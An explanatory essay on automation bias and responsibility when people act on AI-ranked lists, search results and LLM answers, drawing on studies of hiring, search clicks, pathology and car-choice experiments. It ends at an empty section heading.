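# Automation bias and responsibility when people act on AI-ranked search results

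## What is automation bias, and why does a ranked list raise a question of responsibility?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion while discounting evidence against it or not looking for any. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It matters wherever software ranks options and a person chooses among them, which now includes web search, medicine, hiring and police work.

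Suppose a recruiter has one post to fill and 200 applications, which her employer's hiring software has ranked by estimated fit. She reads the first ten and hires the applicant in second place. The decision is formally hers, since she could have read all 200 and nobody told her to stop at ten, but it is less clear who decided that the other 190 would go unread.

The recruiter left 190 of the 200 applications unread by stopping after the first ten, but she made no judgement about any of the 190 and could give no reason for passing over number 57 in particular. Stopping there made sense only because the applications were ranked. If they had arrived in alphabetical order, a recruiter who read ten and hired one of those applicants would look negligent. If her shortcut is defensible, it is because of a ranking that a software company built and her employer bought, quite possibly so that nobody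 would have to read all 200. No one considered number 57, but the recruiter, her employer and the software company all contributed to that outcome.

### What happens before anyone chooses

A ranked output is a list of options that a system has ordered by estimated relevance, fit or likelihood. Examples include a page of search results and the candidate list from a police face search, which orders possible matches by similarity. A chatbot that names a single best option gives the user a ranked list cut to one item. Software that informs a choice a person formally makes is a decision-support system, whatever form its output takes.

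Before the recruiter opens her list, the software may have dropped applicants who lacked a keyword, so that her 200 are what remains of a larger pool she never sees. It has also ranked them. Researchers use "position bias" for the effect of an item's place on whether people notice and choose it, apart from its quality, and "trust bias" for the part of that effect that comes from judging an item better because it ranks high. Many systems also attach a score or a reason, such as "94% match". The gap between 94 and 71 looks like a measurement in a way that rank alone does not, though the recruiter usually doesn't know how often people who score 71 do the job well.

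She can correct some of this by scrolling further down or ignoring the scores, but she can do nothing for an applicant whom the software removed before the list reached her.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the standard division of automation bias mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. People commit an error of commission when they act on wrong advice without checking it against other information. They commit an error of omission when they fail to act because the system did not alert them. If the CV of the applicant in second place clearly shows that he lacks a licence the job requires, hiring him is an error of commission. If the best applicant was at number 57, the recruiter has made an error of omission.

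In a cockpit, an omission is a particular event that the pilot missed, such as a fault that set off no warning. A ranked list creates the conditions for omission every time, because everything below the point where the reader stops is effectively unflagged. Omissions are also harder to discover than errors of commission. A bad hire becomes visible within months, but the recruiter never hears that the candidate ranked 57th went to work somewhere else. An employer who judges the software by the quality of the people hired will therefore see the errors of commission and almost none of the omissions.

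Automation bias is a tendency, but experimenters can count instances of over-reliance, in which people accept a system's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, distinct from the attitude of trust. A person can distrust a tool and still rely on it to save time. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which people reject advice that was right. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

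Alberdi (2009) warned that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people err with computer support, and so lead organisations to favour remedies, such as retraining the user, that miss some of the causes. That seems right, and it is a reason to use the term only to count outcomes, leaving open whether the person was lazy, overworked or using a poorly designed screen.

### From control rooms to chatbots

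Concern about automation bias predates the term. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process could add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought for how to support the operator in doing them. The operator has to watch a system that mostly works, notice when it fails, and then take over, which requires manual skill and the ability to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge saw an irony in this, because the more advanced the control system is, the more may depend on the human contribution. A recruiter working from a ranked list is in a similar position, responsible for the exceptions but poorly equipped to spot them.

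The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied this in experiments. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom flew with the aid, according to a trade press account, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid was very reliable but imperfect, and participants who flew without it did better than those who had it.

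*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA study, compared people's performance on exactly the same events with and without an automated aid. It attributed the omission errors, at least, in which people missed something, to the presence of the aid and not to a general tendency towards complacency. The aid also modestly improved performance on all the events where the automation made no error. Nearly all later research shows the same pattern of aids helping when they work and hurting when they fail.

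Because students may not behave like pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays in place of dials, through flight scenarios that allowed both kinds of error. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" confirming cues that had not been there. This makes it harder to settle responsibility by asking users whether they checked.

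*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises two reviews of clinical decision support. The 2012 review found that clinicians across several specialties gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice at rates of 6% to 11%. The 2017 review found that wrong advice made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely.

The most authoritative summary of the evidence on AI is in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that how large and persistent it is appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong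 suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Bengio and colleagues also report that evidence on generative AI has accumulated since January 2025, but that researchers still have little access to data on real use and few long-term studies. The claim that AI users show automation bias is now well supported, but it is much harder to say how large the bias is in a given office or clinic, partly because of how researchers count it.

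### How to count reliance

In most experiments, a participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice, and answers again. In an invented example, a recruiter does this for 100 applicants, deciding whether each one meets the job requirements. The software is right in 80 cases and the recruiter, working alone, in 60.

| Software's advice | Recruiter's first judgement | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
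|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **78** | **22** |

Three rates matter for what follows:

- **Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance):** 14 of 20, or 70%.
- **Right advice rejected (under-reliance):** 8 of 80, or 10%.
- **Correct first judgements abandoned for wrong advice:** 6 of 12, or 50%.

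With the software's help the recruiter's accuracy rose from 60% to 78%. Her employer would call that a success, and it is one. Yet she went along with the software in 14 of the 20 cases where it was wrong. There is no contradiction here, because accuracy counts all 100 cases and over-reliance counts only 20. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *u* the share of right advice that she rejects, and *o* the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Then:

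accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)

In the table, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Suppose the employer then buys software that is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the recruiter checks less because it is so good, so that she accepts 90% of the wrong advice. Accuracy rises again, to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but she now catches one error in ten instead of three in ten. The first version of the software would have scored 80% with nobody reviewing it, so in this example her checking makes the result slightly worse.

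Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, 16 of which reported the accuracy of final decisions. They point out that accuracy alone doesn't show whether people relied on the system well. Neither does the rate of agreement with the system (86% in the table) or the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer (30 of 44, or 68%), because both count good and bad switches alike.

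Even the 70% needs careful interpretation, because in 8 of those 14 cases the recruiter had already made the same mistake. The advice changed nothing in those cases, although it did deprive her of a chance to be corrected. For this reason, many recent studies look only at cases where the first judgement and the advice differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four possible outcomes: the person is right and keeps her answer, is right and switches to the wrong one, is wrong and accepts the correction, or is wrong and rejects it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two scores. Relative AI reliance is the share of the person's correctable mistakes that she lets the system correct, here 24 of 32, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is the share of her correct judgements that she keeps when the advice is wrong, here 6 of 12, or 50%. The abandonment rate in the list above is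 100% minus the second score.

The same behaviour can look mild or alarming depending on the denominator, as an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues illustrates. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The experts' estimates improved on average, with the mean error falling from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points when they had no time limit. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, which is about 7% of all assisted assessments but 57% of the switches.

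The published automation bias rate is 38 of 560, about 7%. The 560 assessments include many in which this error could not occur, because the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. In the invented table, the error occurs in 6 of all 100 assessments, but in 6 of the 12 where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. The pathologists' rate in such cases must also have been higher than 7%. However, the experts did not do the task a second time without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may only reflect experts guessing differently on different days.

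When people give estimates on a scale, researchers can use a finer measure called the weight of advice. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The pathologists averaged 0.51 on a version of this measure, so they gave the AI's estimates about as much weight as their own.

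All these measures assume a first judgement, so they don't cover the recruiter with 200 applications, who formed no opinion of the 190 she didn't read and so had none for the ranking to overturn. Somebody would have to read those 190 to count her errors of omission. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a related problem with chatbots, where influence builds up over a conversation and there may be no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects advice. The rates also may not carry over to people who do the job for a living, because the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers.

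### Who answers for the 190

Three parties are involved in the hire. The provider is the company that built the software. The organisation, which EU law calls the "deployer", is the employer that uses it. The user is the recruiter, who has the final say, meaning the formal power to accept, change or reject what the system proposes. Human oversight, a more demanding standard, means arrangements that let people understand, check and overrule a system while it is in use. A recruiter with an afternoon to review 200 applications may have the final say but very little oversight.

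Responsibility, accountability and liability are also distinct, though people often use the words interchangeably. Someone is responsible for an outcome if they can fairly be praised or blamed for it, accountable if they have to explain and answer for it, and liable if they have to pay or face a sanction under the law.

These can fall on different parties. Suppose the software ranked the applicant at number 57 low because it marks down gaps in employment, and she had spent two years caring for a parent. The recruiter may have to account for the hire to her manager, but it is hard to blame her for a rule she could not see. The employer may be liable to the applicant, depending on the law, even if no single employee did anything wrong. The people who wrote the rule may deserve the most blame but never have to explain it to anyone. If the recruiter is blamed anyway because she was the last person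 to handle the decision, she has become what some writers call a "moral crumple zone".

Making people formally accountable may not make them check more carefully. When Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

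An employer who says that the recruiter was there to catch mistakes is predicting how she would behave, and experiments on automation bias going back to the 1990s suggest that this prediction will often be wrong. The employer could have known that. But the fact that her mistake was predictable does not by itself excuse the recruiter, just as we still fine drivers for speeding even though we know many will do it. She could have read twenty applications, or opened a few from the middle of the list to see whom the software had ranked lower. How much of the fault is hers depends on what she could reasonably have noticed, and on whether her employer gave her the time to notice it.

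## Why do people pick what is ranked first, and when is that reasonable?

The recruiter hired the applicant in second place, and the ranking could have influenced her choice in two ways. It put his application in front of her early, before she got tired or found someone good enough. It may also have made her read his CV more generously because she assumed that anyone near the top belonged there, which is called trust bias. People who never reach the better option need more time or a shorter list, but those who read it and pass it over need a reason to doubt the ranking.

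An employer who sees only whom she picked can't tell which of these happened, or whether the top applicants really were the best. Researchers who study web search have tackled this problem by changing the order of the results without telling users.

### Changing the order in secret

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable eye data looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. They paid much less attention to results below the sixth, which they usually had to scroll to see.

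The gap between the first two results could mean that students trusted Google's order, or that Google usually put the better page first. To find out which, the researchers ran a second round, with usable eye-tracking data from 16 students. Software between the browser and Google set the order of the results. Six students saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges compared the snippets (the title and short extract that Google shows for each page) and noted which looked more promising. The table counts the searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results.

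| Snippet the judges preferred | Normal order: first / second clicked | Top two swapped: first / second clicked |
|---|---|---|
| The one in first place | 19 / 1 | 15 / 1 |
| The one in second place | 5 / 2 | 10 / 7 |
| Neither | 9 / 1 | 11 / 3 |

In the bottom row, where the judges saw no difference between the two snippets, students chose the first result 20 times and the second 4 times. Quality did matter to them, since the second result did better when it was the better one, but students still chose the first more often. A longer version of the work, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), reports that students missed the better link significantly more often when it was ranked second (p = 0.003). That test treats every click as independent, although a handful of students made all of them.

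It is less certain that trust explains the pattern. The 2005 paper concluded that users have "substantial trust" in the search engine, while the 2007 version concluded only that position influences clicks and offered trust as a conjecture. The more cautious wording seems right, because the eye data from the first round allow another explanation. When students clicked on the first result, the camera had recorded an earlier look at the second in only 56.8% of cases, and at the fifth in 8.6%. The camera missed some looks (it recorded one at the clicked result only 90.6% of the time), but many students evidently clicked before comparing the results, so they can't have judged the second to be worse.

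Pan, Gay and colleagues (2007), in *In Google We Trust*, drew the stronger conclusion that students heavily favoured higher-ranked results even when the snippets were less relevant. Their team overlapped with Joachims's and used the same three orderings, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

Joachims and colleagues report that students who saw the reversed pages adapted by looking at more results and clicking further down the page. The average rank of the results they clicked on went from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80. Despite the extra effort, they ended up on pages that the judges considered less relevant.

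### How far a bad result gets at the top

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, ran a similar test with 30 science undergraduates in Dublin. The students answered 16 computer science questions, such as who invented Java, using a copy of Google that they believed was real. It showed stored results, half the time in Google's order and half the time in reverse. The researchers recorded the first result that each student clicked on. The table below gives the figures for the items that Google had ranked first and tenth.

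| | Shown at the top | Shown at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first-ranked item | 70% | 10% |
| Google's tenth-ranked item | 41% | 2% |

When Google's tenth result was placed at the top of the page and its first result at the bottom, students clicked on the tenth four times as often as the first. Some students still looked down the page for the better result, so Keane and colleagues call the bias partial.

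Keane and colleagues were also unconvinced that trust caused the bias toward high-ranked results. People may instead "satisfice", taking the first option that is good enough rather than looking for the best. A satisficer picks high-ranked results because she sees them first, and would also favor early results in a randomly ordered list. Keane and colleagues cite two earlier findings by O'Brien and Keane that suggest this. The bias persisted when people chose from plain text lists, and people chose a very relevant result more often when it came before many irrelevant ones than when it followed other fairly relevant ones.

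*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, repeated the three orderings with 25 students in Germany a decade after the Cornell work. Google's first-ranked result received about 80% of first clicks in its usual position, about 55% when it was second and about 50% when it was last. Students who saw the reversed pages spent 37.6 seconds on them, compared with 16.5 seconds for the normal order. In a statistical model of the study's data, position influenced where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had about four times as much influence as position on what they clicked.

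When placed at the bottom of the page, the best result kept about half the clicks in Germany but only 10% in Dublin. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Half of the German tasks asked for one particular page, such as a zoo's homepage, so the other nine results were of no use. When the question is who invented Java, many pages have the answer, and a student can take the first adequate one. The German students may also have been unusually good searchers, because most of them studied library and information science. A sample of 25 split into three groups is also too small to show that people in general have become less trusting.

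People who are looking hard for something also do worse when it is ranked low. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, put the result people needed at different positions on the first page. When it was low on the page, people took longer and found it less often, especially when they wanted a piece of information rather than a particular site.

### Clicks as a product of two chances

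Search engineers often model a click as the result of two steps. The user has to examine a position in the list, and then has to judge that the item there is worth opening:

chance of a click = (chance that the user examines the position) × (chance that she accepts the item there)

In the Dublin figures, the best item got 7 times as many first clicks at the top of the list as at the bottom, while the worst got about 20 times as many. These multiples would be the same if the second factor depended only on the item, as the simplest version assumes, because rank would then affect only whether people look at a page, not how convincing they find it.

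Trust bias would produce this difference. We can include it in the model by letting the second factor depend on rank as well as on the item. A high rank helps a strong page mainly by getting it seen, since the page is convincing at any position. It helps a weak page more, because more people see the page and those who do judge it more favorably. But satisficing could also produce the difference. If the worst item is in tenth place, most people stop before reaching it because they have already seen better ones. More people get that far if the best item is there, because the nine above it are weaker. The chance of examining the tenth position therefore depends on the other nine items, and clicks alone can't show which explanation is right.

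Suppose that an irrelevant item is at rank 1, where users examine it with probability 0.9 and, if they examine it, accept it with probability 0.4. A relevant item is at rank 5, where these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. Users would then click the irrelevant item in 36% of searches (0.9 × 0.4) and the relevant item in 24% (0.3 × 0.8), even though they are twice as likely to accept the relevant item when they examine it.

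The irrelevant item gets more clicks than the relevant one only because it has both advantages. If users examined rank 5 as often as rank 1, the relevant item would get 720 clicks. If users gave the irrelevant item no extra credit for being ranked first, and accepted it only one time in ten, it would get 90.

### When clicks train the ranking

Search companies use clicks to adjust their rankings because clicks are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect. An engineer who took the figures above at face value would conclude that the irrelevant item was better and leave it on top, where it would get another 360 clicks in the next 1,000 searches. Keane and colleagues warned of this loop. They thought it could also affect rankings based on links between websites, since people tend to link to pages they have found, which are mostly from the top of a list.

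The same loop can occur in hiring software if the provider trains it on which applicants recruiters open or shortlist. The recruiter's choice of the second applicant then counts as evidence that the software ranked him well, even though she chose him partly because of the ranking.

Joachims and colleagues proposed a simple way to get better information from clicks. If someone clicks on the third result and skips the first two, they argued, researchers should infer only that she prefers the third to those two, which she has probably seen. These inferred preferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time in the first round of the study. Guessing would score 50%, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. However, the method yields no preferences when someone clicks on the first result and stops, as many people do.

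Later methods, known as unbiased learning-to-rank, correct the click counts themselves. The basic correction divides each item's clicks by the chance that users examined its position, so clicks from rarely seen positions count for more. The irrelevant item's 360 clicks become 360 ÷ 0.9 = 400, and the relevant item's 240 become 240 ÷ 0.3 = 800, which puts the relevant item ahead.

The basic correction deals with what people saw and leaves trust bias in place. Suppose that a second irrelevant item appears at rank 5 in another 1,000 searches, and that users there accept such items only one time in ten. It gets 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 30 clicks, which the correction turns into 100. Two equally irrelevant items now have scores of 400 and 100, purely because one of them was at the top. To remove this difference, the engineer has to estimate how often users accept irrelevant and relevant items at each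 rank, and then calculate:

estimated relevance = (clicks per examination − acceptance of irrelevant items at that rank) ÷ (acceptance of relevant items at that rank − acceptance of irrelevant items at that rank)

The irrelevant item at rank 1 has an estimated relevance of 0, because the top of the fraction is 0.4 − 0.4. The irrelevant item at rank 5 also gets 0, from 0.1 − 0.1. If the usual acceptance rate for relevant items at rank 5 is 0.8, the relevant item there gets (0.8 − 0.1) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.

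These rates are hard to estimate. An engineer can shuffle some results at random and see how an item's clicks change with its position, which is the Cornell experiment on a much larger scale. But shuffling measures the combined effect of users seeing an item and trusting its rank. To separate the two, she also needs some items whose relevance she has established independently. Users who get shuffled lists will also sometimes get worse results.

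If no recruiter ever reads as far as the applicant at number 57, no correction can help that applicant, because the chance of examination is zero and dividing by zero gives no estimate. The provider would have to move some low-ranked applicants up the list or pay someone to read their applications.

### Does a high rank change what people believe?

The experiments described so far infer trust from clicks. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, asked people about trust directly. In three online experiments, they showed 3,196 participants a page of ten results for a question about Covid-19, with the accurate results in random order. Participants clicked the result they would use to answer the question. They then saw the page again with one result highlighted, and rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that this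 result, or its source, was trustworthy.

As usual, people clicked higher-ranked results more often. The order was random, so the quality of the results can't explain this. Each step down the page cut the odds of a click on an accurate result by about 16%, so the odds in tenth place were roughly a fifth of those in first. In the first experiment, an accurate result at the top had a 22% chance of a click, about twice what it would have had if position made no difference.

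But rank had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people thought a result was, whether or not they had clicked on it, or on how relevant they rated it. This is fairly direct evidence against trust bias, which is supposed to make high-ranked items seem better. Williams-Ceci and colleagues think convenience is the more likely reason for the clicks.

For some participants, one of the top three results was replaced with false claims. Only 2.6% of the people who saw a false result clicked on it, and participants rated false results 1.56 points below accurate ones. This is evidence against the idea that people will believe anything at the top of the page.

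This finding is only partly reassuring. Williams-Ceci and colleagues used blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that Covid is a hoax, and tested them beforehand to make sure people would recognise them. Their participants were younger, more liberal and more supportive of vaccination than the general population. Considering whether to trust one highlighted result is also different from searching in a hurry. Rank might sway a quick choice even if it has no effect on a considered rating.

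The low figure for false results is compatible with the 41% in Dublin. The weak items in Dublin were pages on the right subject that were less useful, which a snippet may not show. A high rank probably influences people most when an item's faults are hard to see at a glance, as they often are in CVs.

The strongest claims for the power of rankings concern elections. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about the candidates on a mock search engine that offered everyone the same pages, but in an order that favoured one candidate for some participants and a rival for others. Epstein and Robertson reported that a biased order could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and that they could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.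 The percentage is relative to initial support, so if 50 of 100 people backed the favoured candidate beforehand, a 20% shift means that 60 did so afterwards.

According to Williams-Ceci and colleagues, Epstein and colleagues later found that warning people the results were biased could reduce the effect on how far they trusted the candidates. But Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, did not find an effect of order alone. They showed a balanced set of results to people with mild opinions on five debated topics, and varied how strongly the ranking favoured one side. Opinions changed by about the same amount whichever way the ranking leaned. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the view supported by most of the pages they had opened.

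These findings can be reconciled if rankings persuade mainly by determining what people read. A voter who opens the top five pages of a biased list reads five pages in favour of one candidate, and may reasonably come to think better of that candidate even if she doesn't believe the first result is more reliable than the tenth. On this account, Epstein and Robertson's effect can be real even though rank has little influence on trust, and it should shrink when people read widely enough. It is also harder to fix than misplaced trust, because a voter who heeds a warning not to trust the ranking still doesn't know what is in the pages she hasn't opened.

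Some people rely on the ranking instead of judging the source. The Maclean's article *Study shows students rely on search engines to determine credibility* describes research in which one student was asked what website she was using. She said she didn't know and that it was "the first thing that came up". Only 10% of the participants mentioned a site's author or the author's credentials, and none of those participants verified them.

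### When it pays to check

Following a ranking is often sensible. When Keane and colleagues gave 14 other students shuffled results and asked them to put the most useful first, the students' average order was very close to Google's. A person who clicked the top result without reading the others would usually have got the one she wanted. Schultheiß and colleagues cite research by Schaer and others that found top results were only slightly more relevant than results far down the list. If so, people who stop looking early often lose little.

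Whether to check can be put as a comparison of costs. A check is worth making if

(chance that the top item is wrong) × (chance that the check catches it) × (loss if the error gets through) > cost of the check

Suppose the top item is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check costs $10. If an error costs $1,000, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40, four times what it costs. If an error costs $200, checking saves an average of only $8, so it is reasonable to skip the check, and a person who does so isn't to blame for the occasional error it would have caught.

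Now suppose that the user believes the error rate is 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure.

| | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving at the true error rate (5%) | 40: check | 8: skip |
| Saving at the rate she believes (0.5%) | 4: skip | 0.8: skip |

She skips the check in both cases. When the loss is 200, that is the right decision, though she based it on a wrong figure. When the loss is 1,000, she saves 10 but gives up 40. She reasoned correctly from what she believed, so any criticism has to be about whether she should have known better or whether somebody should have told her. She didn't need a precise figure, because with a loss of 1,000 the check is worth doing at any error rate above 1.25%, or one in 80.

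A belief like hers is easy to acquire from experience, because errors she never discovers look like successes. If the software is wrong 5% of the time and she discovers one error in ten, she will see an error rate of 0.5%, and more experience will only make her surer of that figure. Recruiters are especially prone to this mistake because they almost never learn about the good applicants whose applications they didn't read.

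The formula leaves out the harm done when a person who checks rejects a right answer. Suppose she does so in 4% of the cases where the top item is right, and that each such mistake also does 1,000 in harm. The expected harm is 0.95 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 38. Subtracting that from the 40 she gains by catching errors leaves 2, so the check is no longer worth 10. A novice is more likely to reject right answers, so it can be reasonable for her to accept a ranking that an expert ought to question.

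People also don't seem to adjust to the stakes as much as the calculation requires. Williams-Ceci and colleagues point to several studies in which people still relied on rank when they searched for health information. Psychologists who describe people as "cognitive misers", who save mental effort where they can, expect them to drop their shortcuts when a mistake would be serious. Habit may be one reason they don't. Most web searches have low stakes, and someone who has rightly clicked on the first result thousands of times may keep doing so when checking whether a treatment works.

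For the recruiter, much depends on what counts as a check. Reading the 190 unread applications at three minutes each would take her nine and a half hours, which few employers would think worthwhile for one post. Reading ten of them, picked at random, would take half an hour. She would probably not find the best applicant that way, but she would learn something about how often the software ranks good people low, which she could use in every later hire. The loss in the calculation also depends on whose losses she counts. A good applicant whose application nobody read has lost a chance at a job, and the recruiter does not bear that loss unless the law or her employer makes her.

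The effort needed to check a result also depends on the tool's design. On a page of search results, the next option is one line down, and comparing the two takes seconds. When an AI assistant gives a single answer, the user has to find the alternatives herself.

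## What changes when the search tool gives an answer or names a best option?

With a page of links, the reader opens the sources, compares them and draws a conclusion herself. AI search does much of this work before she sees anything, using a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write an answer. This saves her time when the answer is right, but otherwise she has to spot a mistake in work she didn't do.

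### From a question to a recommendation

Most AI search products begin like an ordinary search engine. Software turns the question into one or more queries, retrieves matching pages, and selects the pages or passages the model will draw on, perhaps a handful out of thousands. The model then writes a single text from them, often adding information from its training. If the user asked what to buy or whom to vote for, the text may contain a short list with a named first choice.

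An option can drop out at any of these steps, and the user sees only the result of the last one. According to Stanford APARC, a research centre on the Asia-Pacific, researchers asked five AI models from three companies which party various voters should support in Japan's general election of February 2026. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voter profiles with left-leaning policy positions. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could reach. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an article about the same study, notes that the party's website is free to read and was among the sources the models cited most. When asked to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models classified every major newspaper and TV network correctly but often labelled the party's site independent journalism. A voter who saw that site in a list of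 links could have recognised whose it was.

AI search weakens cues such as who published a page. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* that a list of links lets people see whether separate sources agree. An AI answer may cite its sources, but the links are less prominent, and the text does not always match the pages it cites.

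The user gets other cues instead, such as a fluent explanation, a reason for each recommendation and sometimes a statement that the model is unsure. Most of these come from the model that wrote the answer, so they are a poor independent check on it. A publisher's name can warn a reader that the search engine ranked a page too high, but the tone of an answer gives no warning when the model is confidently wrong.

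### Two experiments on choosing a car

Spatharioti and colleagues tested how people's decisions change when a search tool gives them written answers instead of links. In spring 2023 they recruited 90 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants imagined that they ran a delivery business and chose between two SUVs in each of five tasks. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length, so every task had a correct answer. Some participants used a search engine that returned links from Bing. The others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose without links and couldn't hold a conversation.

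On the first four tasks, where the AI tool was usually right, 95.3% of decisions were correct with AI search and 92.3% with ordinary search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group took an estimated 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary search group.

The researchers chose the fifth task because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong, often giving a Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. With ordinary search, 93% of participants chose the right car, compared with 47% with AI search. Yet the two groups rated the reliability of their results almost identically, and the AI group enjoyed the experience far more (4.41 out of 5, against 3.10).

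The number of queries that people made on the fifth task helps to explain the failures.

| Queries made with the AI tool | People | Got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car | Got right answers and chose the right car |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Two | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Four or more | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| **Total** | **51** | **27** | **24** |

All 27 people who got a wrong answer followed it, and Spatharioti and colleagues found that none of them tried to refine the query or ask again. People who made four or more queries got accurate responses throughout, so their extra queries were not attempts to check a wrong answer. Whether people got a right answer depended mainly on how they happened to word the question. Among those who asked only once, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the researchers' wording, while those who got a right one tended to have rephrased it.

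The estimates also suggest roughly when the faster tool, AI search, would lead to fewer correct decisions overall. If its three-point advantage on easy tasks was real, this would happen once more than about 6% of tasks were as hard as the fifth task. If that advantage was due to chance, it would happen with any number of such hard tasks.

In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool for three similar tasks, and the researchers varied only how it displayed numbers. One group saw plain text. Another saw numbers in red where the model's confidence was low and in green where it was high, and a third saw only the low-confidence numbers marked, also in red. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to the number as it generated the text, and red meant 50% or less.

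The third task was again the hard one. Only 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. The highlighting worked mostly by getting people to make follow-up queries. Among people in the two highlighting groups whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 made a meaningful follow-up query in the second task, where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so in the third. In the plain-text group, 19 people asked for the whole comparison in both tasks. All 19 chose correctly in the second task and incorrectly in the third, and only 2 made a meaningful follow-up query in either.

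The experiment tested the warning under favourable conditions. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third task, so people who asked again could expect a better answer. The red figures also tended to appear where the mistakes were. Spatharioti and colleagues caution that a model's probabilities don't necessarily match how often it is correct, and that training on human preferences can make the mismatch worse.

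Highlighting was less successful in an experiment reported in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. Highlighting uncertain words, showing a standing disclaimer, and implying the answer without stating it each reduced over-reliance in some set-ups, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. One possible reason is that users can look up a doubtful cargo figure, but may have nothing specific to look up when the doubtful word is part of a logical argument.

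The second car experiment used GPT-3, an even older model than GPT-3.5, because the researchers needed access to its probabilities. The experiments are evidence about how people behave when an answer is wrong, but they don't show how often today's AI search is wrong, because both models are long obsolete. Participants also received a flat fee, and Spatharioti and colleagues concede that some may have thought their job was to repeat the tool's answer.

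### Better answers, fewer checks

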